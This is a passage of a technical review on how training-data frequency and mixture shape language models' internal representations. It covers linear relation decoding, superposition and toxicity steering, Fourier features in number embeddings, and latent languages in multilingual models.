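The same W and b that take "France" to "Paris" would then take "Japan" to "Tokyo". To find W, the researchers calculate how each number in o changes with a small change in each number in s, and average the results over eight examples of the relation. The factor β corrects for a tendency to underestimate the slope.

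To test the approximation, researchers use it to calculate an edit to one subject's vector that should make the model give another subject's answer. For example, an edit to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model predict that he plays the guitar. The share of edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

The study covered about two dozen factual relations in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, and in the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Because OLMo's training data and its order are public, the researchers were able to count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to about two trillion.

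Causality scores correlated more strongly with subject-object co-occurrence counts (0.82) than with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality rose above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations that passed a model's threshold early in training already had high scores at that point, and some relations scored well without reaching it.

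A hypothetical example shows how the mixture could affect whether a model encodes a relation linearly. Suppose the relation's typical subject and object appear together twice per billion tokens of encyclopedia text, and nowhere else. If a model is trained on two trillion tokens and 10% are encyclopedia text, the training data includes 200 billion tokens of it, and the pair appears 400 times. If the share rises to 25%, the pair appears 1,000 times. A model like OLMo-7B would then reach the threshold and probably encode the relation linearly, while one like OLMo-1B would still be far short of its own threshold. Relations found mainly in the text that the encyclopedia replaced would appear less often and be less likely to be encoded linearly.

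A model can state a fact correctly without encoding it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the relation's causality score was only 44%, and star-constellation pairs appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. So two models could give the same answers but represent the facts differently if one was trained on more astronomy text.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict how often a term appeared in the training data from how linearly the model represented its relation. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on unseen relations. About 70% of its estimates of object counts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The mean error was 2.1 on a natural-log scale, a typical factor of about eight. A version that used only the language model's probabilities and accuracy had a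 mean error of 4.2, a factor of about 67.

The method transferred fairly well from OLMo to GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for the version without linearity measures and 31% for always guessing the average. In the other direction it did less well, at 49% against 41% for both alternatives. Estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were little better than guessing the average. The individual estimates for GPT-J varied greatly in quality:

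| Term | Fact used for the estimate | Estimated count | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Menangle Park's country | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Portuguese | Brazil's language | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Boötes | Arcturus's constellation | 974,550 | 2,817 |
| Princess Diana | Prince William's mother | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Princess Diana | Prince Harry's mother | 131 | 27,094 |

The two estimates for Princess Diana differ by a factor of 44 for the same model. Doubling a domain's share at most doubles a term's count, a change well within the method's typical error. Averaging over many terms would help if their errors were independent, but the method did especially badly on constellations as a group, so some errors are probably correlated.

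These findings don't prove that frequency causes linearity, and Merullo and colleagues don't claim that it does, because training new models on altered data would have cost too much. Relations whose pairs frequently appear together also differ from other relations in ways besides frequency. For example, a country's capital is one of the best-known facts about it, while few people are known for who their father is.

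*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such differences matter. It examined 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and measured faithfulness, which is how often the linear approximation gives the same answer as the model. Faithfulness was 88% for capital cities and 7% for fathers. Its rank correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.46, and its correlation with the object's own frequency was 0.57. A stronger predictor, at 0.74, used no information about the relation. It measured how strongly a subject's vector already favored the answer when the prompt was just the subject's name followed by "is known for".

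The lower correlation does not directly contradict the earlier 0.82, since the two studies used different scores, counted words differently and calculated different kinds of correlation. Frequency could also make an answer prominent in the subject's vector. But if prominence matters this much, 1,000 co-occurrences in passing mentions might have less effect than 1,000 in sentences about the subject.

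Rohweder and colleagues also encountered the start-of-text problem that may affect the subword study. In Qwen3 8B, the vectors for subjects at the start of the prompt were unusually large. Putting a line break before the subject raised their predictor's correlation with faithfulness from 0.34 to 0.66.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence that frequency changes a model's behavior. They trained 163-million-parameter models from scratch on 1.1 billion tokens each, with three seeds per setting. The models had to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Ordinary text mentions a few countries very often and most countries rarely. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country had appeared more often in their training data, which in this example is France, the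 wrong answer. When the researchers evened out the mentions in the ordinary text, this habit became much weaker. When they also evened out the mentions in the synthetic comparison sentences they had added, the habit almost disappeared and the models learned to compare areas sooner.

The share of comparison sentences mattered too. At 0.01% of the training text, the models never learned the task and ended up picking the country in a particular position, first or last. At 0.1% they began to answer correctly after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000. These experiments changed the mixture and kept the total amount of text fixed, so they come close to the test the hypothesis needs, but they measured the models' answers rather than their internal representations. The models may also have memorized some comparisons, since the main experiments tested them on countries and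 pairs from the training text.

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that the vectors for frequent words reach their final positions sooner than those for rare words in OLMo and Pythia, another open model family. During training, the distances between word vectors also came to reflect differences in the words' frequency rank. This evidence is observational, but it suggests that frequency affects how models represent single words as well as facts.

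### Competition for space

What a model learns depends on more than how many times a fact appears in training. In the biography experiment by Gu and colleagues, small models recalled almost nothing when biographies were too small a share of the text, even after thousands of repetitions. While the share was above 40%, the training needed rose roughly in inverse proportion to it, as it would if only the count mattered. Below 40%, the training needed rose much faster.

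Gu and colleagues argue that the cause is limited capacity. If so, removing some of the biographies at random should increase the number a model memorizes, because each remaining one then appears more often. In their experiments, models trained on fewer biographies did memorize more of them in total.

Representations also have limited room. A model often encodes a feature, such as "is in French", as a direction in its vector space. A space with 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a model probably has many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, if few of the features are active at once. This is called superposition. When features were active more often, the network stored only the two most important ones,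 each in its own dimension.

Overlap has a cost, because changing one feature also changes any feature whose direction overlaps with it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether more training data about a topic gives that topic a more separate direction. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

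Here vᵢ and vⱼ are unit vectors, so the overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, some overlap is unavoidable. A result called the Welch bound says that the largest entanglement is at least

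√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three features in a plane, this bound is √(1/4) = 0.5. Three directions 120 degrees apart reach it, with an entanglement of 0.5 each. With directions at 0, 80 and 100 degrees, the first feature has an entanglement of only 0.17, while the other two have 0.94. One feature can therefore have a nearly separate direction, but the other two must then lie close to the same line.

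The researchers first trained tiny transformers with four-dimensional vectors on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, and the researchers treated the 12 sequences as features. For 12 features in four dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43, although 12 directions cannot be spread evenly enough to reach it. They varied how much data one source contributed and trained ten models with different seeds on each mixture. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward the other features' average of around 0.8.

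Of these studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that proportions affect representations. It included all three sources throughout, changed only their proportions, and measured the vectors themselves. But the features were artificial, and the vectors were about a thousand times smaller than those of a typical language model.

### Adding toxic text to a larger model

Li and colleagues then tested the idea on toxic language in OLMo-1B. Developers usually filter toxic text out of their training data, so a model might represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with other topics. They combined C4, a dataset of cleaned web text, with posts from 4chan, a forum known for its offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds per mixture.

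They fitted a linear probe to the output of each attention head to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones, using 8,960 labeled examples. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained only on C4, by about 0.9, apparently in percentage points. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate. The researchers then listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 11 toxic tokens for the 4chan model and about six for the C4-only model.

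Steering produced a much larger difference. This method shifts the outputs of selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. They scored the toxicity of the resulting text from 0 to 100 and used the model's loss on ordinary web text to measure how much steering harmed the model.

| Steering | Toxicity, C4 only | Loss, C4 only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan | Loss, with 10% 4chan |
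|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the clean model, at nearly the same loss. The gap under weak steering was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the 4chan model scored 20.1 and the clean model 24.8. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by 0.28.

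The design confounds the share of 4chan text with the length of training. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, adding 4chan text lengthened the training runs from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. (If all 5.6 billion extra tokens were 4chan text, the highest share was nearer 22% than 25%.) The model with the most toxic text therefore trained on 28% more text than the model with none, and longer training alone could improve a probe. Li and colleagues had a good reason to keep C4 fixed, since cutting it would have created a different confound. An extra run with 5.6 billion more tokens of C4 would have separated the effect of toxic text from the effect of longer training. They compared models at equal token counts on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where scores ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, but they report no such comparison for the probes or the steering.

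The model with 10% 4chan text trained on only about a tenth more text than the clean one. This extra training might well account for a difference of one percentage point in probe accuracy, but it is hard to see how it alone could cut toxicity under weak steering from 36 to 16.

The statistical test for the probes is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0002 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18, but they do not say what counted as one observation. The obvious candidate is the attention head, but each model has 384 of them (24 layers of 16), and an ordinary t-test on that many heads, with an interval this narrow, would give a p-value below one in a billion. In any case, heads from the same model are not independent evidence about the training data, because they all come from one training run. The relevant sample size is the number of runs, and there were only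 two per mixture. They also do not report how much the probes differed between two runs on the same mixture, which is the comparison needed to rule out chance.

Even if the probe result holds up, it doesn't confirm the explanation. The researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny transformers. In OLMo-1B they measured probe accuracy. That could improve because the model had learned more kinds of toxic language, even if its toxicity direction had not become more separate from other features. The steering results also don't follow the simple pattern of the toy experiment. Above 10% 4chan text, steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean model.

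Overlap between features is not always harmful, either. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appeared in passages of Wikipedia and then reconstruct them. Each word i had a direction wᵢ, and the network estimated whether the word was present as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is in the passage and 0 if not, bᵢ is an adjustable constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The sum runs over all other words and is the interference from them. Interference between unrelated features is noise, so the network does best to keep it small. But "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so overlap between them helps the network reconstruct both. These networks also arranged the months in a circle, for much the same reason as in the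 work of Karkada and colleagues.

This makes entanglement harder to use as a measure of quality. A topic that often appears alongside another may have high entanglement because the overlap is useful, and adding data in which the two still appear together would not necessarily separate their representations.

Prieto and colleagues also found that the arrangement depended on the number of dimensions as well as the data. They gave networks 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, and changed only the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

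On real text, words clustered by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions, and less so when it had 800. Adding weight decay, a common optimizer setting that penalizes large weights, restored the clusters. Keeping 10,000 words distinct by filtering out interference takes a total squared weight of about 10,000. Using correlations between words to compress them into 1,000 dimensions takes a total squared weight of only about 1,000, so weight decay favors that solution. Two networks trained on identical text can therefore arrange the same words differently if one has wider vectors or stronger weight decay.

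## Number representations: separating data from architecture, optimizer and tokenizer

Fu and colleagues ran controlled pre-training experiments to separate the effects of training text from those of architecture and optimizer on how models represent the numbers 0 to 999. They trained models with roughly 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and examined the embedding of each number. When they changed the numbers in the text in some ways, a probe could no longer read a number's last digit from its embedding. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM had the same effect.

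### Waves in number embeddings

A Fourier transform breaks a sequence of values into waves of different periods. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied one to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520, in order, from GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave of period 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 repeats with the last digit.

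After extra training on addition, the model used similar waves to add. For 15 + 93, long waves favored answers near 108, while short ones favored even numbers and numbers ending in 8. Removing the short waves from the output of every layer cut accuracy from 99.7% to 27.1%. The same network trained on addition without pre-training had no such peaks and scored 94.4%, often missing the answer by one. Zhou and colleagues concluded that pre-training was crucial. In a smaller GPT-2 model, starting from pre-trained embeddings raised accuracy from 54% to 100%.

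In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, which combines circular and linear components, and use it to add. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) fitted a separate circular probe for each digit. On average, the probes read all of a number's digits correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, even though Llama's tokenizer keeps numbers up to 999 whole and Mistral's splits them into single digits. Levy and Geva presumed that the models' use of base 10 came from the training data, but they did not test this.

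Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in every released model they examined, including several that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings. They also found the peaks in a plain count of how often each number appears in FineWeb-Edu. People write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than their neighbors, so the counts have a period of 10 before any model is trained on the text.

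At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found little of the wave pattern in it, although the smaller OLMo 2 models have the pattern and the 32B model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, later called the pattern almost perfectly universal, but they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters.

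### Why a peak is not enough

Let xₙ be the embedding of the number n, and let N be 1,000. The Fourier component at frequency k/N, which has a period of N/k, is

Fₖ = (1/√N) Σ xₙ exp(−2πikn/N)

Its strength is ‖Fₖ‖². A peak is a frequency that is much stronger than the ones next to it.

The second measurement is the linear probe for a number's last digit, here a logistic regression. Fu and colleagues score it with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for guessing:

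κ = (accuracy − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10)

They report kappa as a percentage, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A kappa of 85.4 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%.

These measurements can disagree completely. Suppose a model stored each number as a single value, equal to 5 times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. If B were 31, the model would store 47 as 5 × 7 + 31 × 4 = 159.

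| Number | Value if B = 0.03 | Value if B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35.00 | 35 |
| 8 | 40.00 | 40 |
| 47 | 35.12 | 159 |
| 48 | 40.12 | 164 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |
| 998 | 42.97 | 3,109 |

When B is 0.03, nine cutoffs separate the ten last digits perfectly. For example, every number ending in 7 lies between 35 and 38, and every number ending in 8 lies between 40 and 43. When B is 31, numbers of similar size lie close together whatever their last digit, so all ten digits recur along the whole line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one per digit, and its highest possible accuracy here is 10.9%.

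The peak at period 10 has the same strength in both cases. The combined strength at period 10 and its harmonics (periods of 5, 2.5, 2 and so on) equals N times the variance of the ten groups' averages. Numbers ending in 8 average exactly 5 more than numbers ending in 7, whatever B is. The probe's success also depends on how widely the numbers within each group spread, which B controls.

Some strength at these periods is still necessary. Without it, all ten groups have the same average embedding, and the best-fitting logistic regression gives every digit a probability of one in ten. (Fu and colleagues state this for any linear probe, which is slightly too strong. The groups {−1, −1, 2} and {1, 1, −2} both average 0, yet a cutoff at 0 classifies four of the six values correctly.)

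Fu and colleagues use "spectral convergence" when different models develop the same peaks, and "geometric convergence" when a linear probe can also read the remainders. In their project summary, they describe the peaks as easy to produce and the geometry as harder to achieve.

### Changing the text

For the data experiments, Fu and colleagues used the same 12-layer transformer and the same optimizer each time.

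| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 | 87% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 | 79% |
| 64-token windows | 72.0 | 75% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 | 58% |
| 8-token windows | 51.7 | 57% |
| 4-token windows | 47.4 | 53% |
| One number per segment | 45.0 | 51% |
| 2-token windows | 40.6 | 47% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | 36% |
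| Numbers resampled at random | About 0 | About 10% |

Only the last two conditions altered the text. To swap numbers, the researchers left every word in place and replaced the numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, in their original order. "Water boils at 100 degrees" might become "Water boils at 24 degrees". To resample, they replaced each number with an independent random draw that preserved how common each number was overall. The other conditions prevented the model from using information outside the current window or segment.

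All the conditions produced nearly the same Fourier peaks. Even when the numbers were resampled, so that the surrounding text gave no information about them, the peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. How often each number appears is therefore enough to create the peaks, but the model needs context to arrange numbers by last digit.

That context includes both words and other numbers. Swapping breaks the link between numbers and words but keeps realistic sequences of numbers, and the resulting score is 28.8. Allowing only one number per segment keeps the link to words but removes the sequences of numbers, and the score is 45.0. Neither score is close to the original. The 45.0 may understate how much words contribute, because each segment ends about halfway to the next number, so the model also loses some of the surrounding text.

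Even with a two-token window, where a number appears with only one other token, the score is 40.6, well above the score for swapped numbers in full-length text. Fu and colleagues do not identify which words provide the information. Prices often end in 9 and estimates in 0, so words like "dollars" and "about" may help.

The original model scored 96.1 for remainders on division by 2, 63.5 for 5, and near chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is oddly low, because a number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5, and converting the last-digit probe's answers would score at least 83.6. Probing for the remainder directly is harder. For example, one linear score must be high for numbers ending in 2 and in 7, which are on opposite sides of a ten-digit circle. A low score can therefore mean that the information is present but arranged in a way that is hard for a linear probe to read.

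### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

The researchers kept the original text fixed and compared the transformer with two linear recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. The recurrent networks read text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary, which they update with mostly linear operations. The researchers trained each architecture with the optimizers AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, and Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole.

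| Architecture | Kappa with Muon | Kappa with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | — | About 0 |

The spectra were again nearly identical for the transformer and the linear recurrent networks. The LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues explain this mismatch with Fisher's discriminant, which finds the direction in which the groups' averages differ most relative to the spread within each group. On this measure, the LSTM's digits were about a hundred times less separable than the transformer's.

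The LSTM was also smaller, with 232 million parameters against 320 million. The researchers argue that size was not the problem because a 4-layer LSTM did no better or worse. This is weak evidence, since a score already at chance has no room to fall. Another of their experiments gives better evidence. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39 without making it appreciably larger. This change made more difference than going from one number per segment to eight.

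The optimizer had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the architecture. Muon did 13 points better than AdamW with the transformer and 3 points worse with Mamba-2. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, at the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. The number vectors therefore differed because Muon trained the rest of the network differently.

The smaller gaps may not mean much. Each score averages 30 runs of the probe, from three seeds and ten splits of the numbers, but these runs appear to use a single trained model. If so, they do not show how much the score would vary if the researchers retrained the language model. The study also lists only one learning rate per optimizer, and a better-tuned AdamW might close part of the 13-point gap. The drop from 85.4 to 28.8 when the numbers were swapped is much less likely to be due to chance.

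### Changing the tokenizer

The researchers tested the effect of tokenization on models trained from scratch on addition alone. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. For 123,456 + 789,789, the last groups add up to 456 + 789 = 1,245, so the answer's last token is 245, with 1 to carry. To get that token, the model has to find the remainder when 1,245 is divided by 1,000. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 10, the last digit of the answer is also the remainder when the sum of the last digits is divided by 10. Here 6 + 9 = 15, which gives 5.

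With both optimizers, these models developed sharp peaks, and probes recovered remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In the other version, every number and every sum fitted in one token, so the model never had to wrap around at 1,000. The probes stayed near chance, and the peaks varied with the optimizer and the seed. With AdamW, only one of the two seeds produced a model that eventually learned to add new pairs of numbers.

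In 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on sums that each fitted in one token, found no peaks, and attributed such peaks to pre-training. But the nine-digit models developed peaks without pre-training on ordinary text. The 2024 model may instead have lacked peaks because its training did not favor computing remainders, whereas training on ordinary text or multi-token addition can.

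The two versions of the task differ in the number of possible problems as well as in tokenization. The single-token version has only about 500,000 problems, each of which the model saw about 1,000 times, while nine-digit numbers allow vastly more. Fu and colleagues therefore also compared two tokenizers on the same six-digit addition task. The peaks and readable remainders appeared with the tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits, but not with the one that kept most numbers whole. This is a better control but still imperfect, because keeping six-digit numbers whole takes about a million number tokens, each of which appears much less often than a three-digit token.

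Models trained on addition in base 15 developed internal representations from which a number's remainder on division by 3, 5 and 15 can be read, instead of 2, 5 and 10. This supports Levy and Geva's guess that the base in the training data determines the base in the representation, at least for models that learn only arithmetic.

These results don't show how the tokenizer affects ordinary pre-training, because all the models trained on FineWeb-Edu used Llama 3's tokenizer. Levy and Geva's probes worked equally well in Llama and Mistral, so different tokenizers can lead to similar digit codes. But the tokenizer may affect how quickly a model learns them. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) found that a 53-million-parameter model reached 90% accuracy on addition 6.6 times sooner with single-digit tokens than with whole-number tokens. A single token for 47 doesn't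 show that the number is four tens and seven units, so the model has to learn this.

### What this means for the data hypothesis

The weak version of the hypothesis looks secure for number embeddings. Changing the numbers in the training text caused models with the same architecture, tokenizer and optimizer to learn very different number embeddings. The researchers measured the embeddings directly, and the differences were far larger than a change of random seed could plausibly produce.

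Whether data causes most of the difference, as the strong version of the claim holds, has no single answer here because the factors interact. Resampling the numbers lowers a transformer's score by 85 points but could not lower the plain LSTM's, which is already at chance. Peng and colleagues' six models are all transformers, which rules out a contrast as large as the one with the LSTM, but the effects of the optimizer and residual connections show that a training or design detail can matter a good deal.

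The answer also depends on the measurement. The models' Fourier peaks alone suggest that the arrangement of the text and the architecture made little difference, while the probe results suggest that both mattered.

Hong and colleagues provide a reason to give the probe more weight, because they found that the arrangement it detects helps a model learn to add. They taught partly trained OLMo 2 models two-digit addition, with a penalty that pulled the number representations toward a chosen shape. A helix raised accuracy by 10 to 30 points, and training for readable remainders alone raised it by 4 to 7 points. A shape with the Fourier peaks but without readable remainders lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points.

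Differences between small models may also fade with more training. Fu and colleagues ran the last-digit probe on eight released models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and all scored above 99. The models in the controlled experiments are larger than GPT-2 but scored lower, probably because of the short training run or the choice of text. The released models still differed on harder remainders. For division by 3, Llama 3 8B scored 99.8, Mamba-2.8B 99.4 and Falcon-Mamba-7B only 48.5. These models were trained on different data, but they also have different designs and tokenizers, so this comparison, like the six-model study, can't isolate the effect of data.

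The effect of the mixture itself remains untested. Fu and colleagues removed structure from a single corpus and never varied the proportions of different domains. Their changes were also much harsher than any a developer would make on purpose. Doubling the share of code would change which numbers are common and which words surround them, but most numbers would still appear in a sensible context. The probe could lose anywhere from nothing to the 57 points it lost when numbers were swapped.

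## Language proportions and the languages models use internally

The effect of proportions is easier to study with languages than with most other domains. Developers disclose language shares more often, and a researcher can raise the share of German from 5% to 20% without much doubt about what counts as German. Language shares therefore provide the most direct evidence so far on whether proportions affect a model's representations.

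### English in the middle layers

When Llama 2 translates the French word "musique" into Japanese, its last layer favors the Japanese word for music. But the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last, shows the English word "music" there first. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) described this pattern in the Llama 2 models, which Meta trained mostly on English text. Researchers call the language that appears in the middle layers the model's latent language.

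*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters to see whether the latent language depends on the training text. All three have 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers.

| Model | Starting point | English | Japanese | Other | Training tokens | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | From scratch | 89.7% | 0.1% | 10.2% | 2,000 billion | 32,000 |
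| Swallow | Llama 2 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 100 billion | 43,176 |
| LLM-jp | From scratch | 50% | 50% | 0% | 300 billion | 96,867 |

A Japanese word often takes several tokens, so the researchers extended the logit lens. At a given layer, they read the probability of the word's first token, fed that token in, read the probability of the second token at the same layer, and so on. They then multiplied these probabilities to get the probability of the whole word. They did this for 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, choosing words that are written with different characters in Chinese and Japanese. The models had to translate a word, repeat it, or fill it in from a description.

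When the answer was in Japanese, the lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers, a mix of English and Japanese in Swallow's, and mostly Japanese in LLM-jp's. When the answer was in French or Chinese, Llama 2 still favored English, and Swallow gave some probability to both English and Japanese, usually more to English. LLM-jp favored Japanese when the answer was in Chinese and English when it was in French.

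The latent language may also affect which answer the middle layers favor. Zhong and colleagues asked models in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts in. Llama 2's middle layers favored September, the usual month in the United States, before the last layers switched to April, the correct answer. September appeared at only one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. During English-to-Chinese translation, the lens showed several languages in layers 20 to 27 of Aya-23-8B, including Japanese, although English was still the strongest. English dominated in Llama 3.1 8B until the final layers, while Chinese dominated most layers of a Chinese adaptation of Llama 2. Cohere describes Aya's training data as balanced but has not published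 the mixture, so outside researchers cannot relate these readings to each language's actual share.

One of Trinley and colleagues' results did not follow the training data. They mixed words from five other languages into French and Chinese sentences and recorded which neurons, the individual units of the MLPs, were active. The French-based texts had more active neurons in common than the Chinese-based ones in all three models, even the one adapted to Chinese. Trinley and colleagues conclude that script and language family matter more here than training data. However, the average difference was at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the five mixed-in languages use the same alphabet as French, so the French-based texts were already more alike.

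### Continued training from the same starting point

Swallow is the most informative of these models because it began as Llama 2. The two have the same layers, starting parameters and first two trillion training tokens, so differences in architecture or in the original random seed cannot explain why Japanese appears in Swallow's middle layers but not in Llama 2's.

But Swallow also trained for longer, and its developers added about 11,000 tokens to its vocabulary. The larger vocabulary affects the measurement as well as the model. Llama 2 has no single token for many Japanese characters, so it spells each one out as three byte tokens. If a layer gave each correct token a probability of 0.8, a word stored as one token would score 0.8, but a two-character word spelled out in six bytes would score 0.8⁶, or 0.26. The lens may therefore understate how much Japanese Llama 2's middle layers contain.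 A better control would be a copy of Llama 2 with Swallow's vocabulary, trained on another 100 billion tokens of English.

The comparison also shows that overall proportions can mislead. Llama 2 was trained on about 1,794 billion English tokens and 2 billion Japanese tokens. Swallow's extra training added 10 billion English tokens and 90 billion Japanese tokens.

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
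| Llama 2, whole training | 89.7% | 0.1% |
| Swallow, added training only | 10% | 90% |
| Swallow, whole training including Llama 2's | 86% | 4% |

Swallow's training data was still 86% English overall. If the Japanese text caused the change, it did so partly because it came last, or because the first 90 billion tokens of a language have a large effect. A list of each language's overall share of the data would not distinguish between these two explanations.

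Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OPENSEAL*, controlled continued training more tightly. They trained two copies of the same OLMo 2 7B checkpoint for another 34.7 billion tokens each, with identical settings. The checkpoint had already been trained on four trillion tokens of mostly English text. One copy learned ten languages, mainly Southeast Asian, from parallel text, in which each English sentence is paired with its translation. The other learned them from separate texts in each language. In both runs, a quarter of the data was English text of the kind OLMo 2 had already trained on, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from that text.

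The researchers then gave both models a Chinese fill-in-the-word task. In both, the logit lens showed English dominating around layer 24 of 32 and Chinese dominating in later layers. At layer 30, Chinese overtook English abruptly and early in training in the model trained on separate texts, but only late in training in the model trained on parallel text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that parallel text makes a model rely more on English and that this may help it transfer knowledge between languages.

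The model that favored English more may have done so simply because it saw more English. By Nguyen and colleagues' own counts, the parallel data contained 8.8 billion English tokens, and the repeated English text added about 8.7 billion. English therefore made up about 50% of that model's training data and 25% of the other's. They also trained a third model that could separate the two explanations. It saw the same English sentences, with unrelated text in place of the translations, and its score for translating out of English fell from 31.1 to 22.0. But their logit-lens comparison does not include this model.

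### How the measurement affects the answer

*Do Llamas Work in English?* proposes that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. An English word at the top of the logit lens therefore does not prove that the model has translated the prompt into English.

A toy model with two numbers per vector shows the difference. The first number represents the concept "music", and the second represents language, positive for English and negative for Japanese. The lens multiplies a layer's vector by each word's output vector. Suppose the output vectors are (5, 1) for the English word and (3, −4) for the Japanese one.

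| Vector | Score, English word | Score, Japanese word | Probability of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer (1, 0) | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Last layer (1, −1) | 4 | 7 | 5% |

The middle vector contains no information about language, since its second number is zero. The lens still gives English a probability of 88%, because the English word's output vector lies further in the direction of the concept.

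Real models seem to separate concept and language in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues took 30 pairs of English and Japanese words with the same meaning and averaged the change in Swallow's vectors between layers 26 and 40. Adding this average to the vector at layer 26 changed the top word from English to Japanese. Most of the change was in a small number of the 5,120 dimensions.

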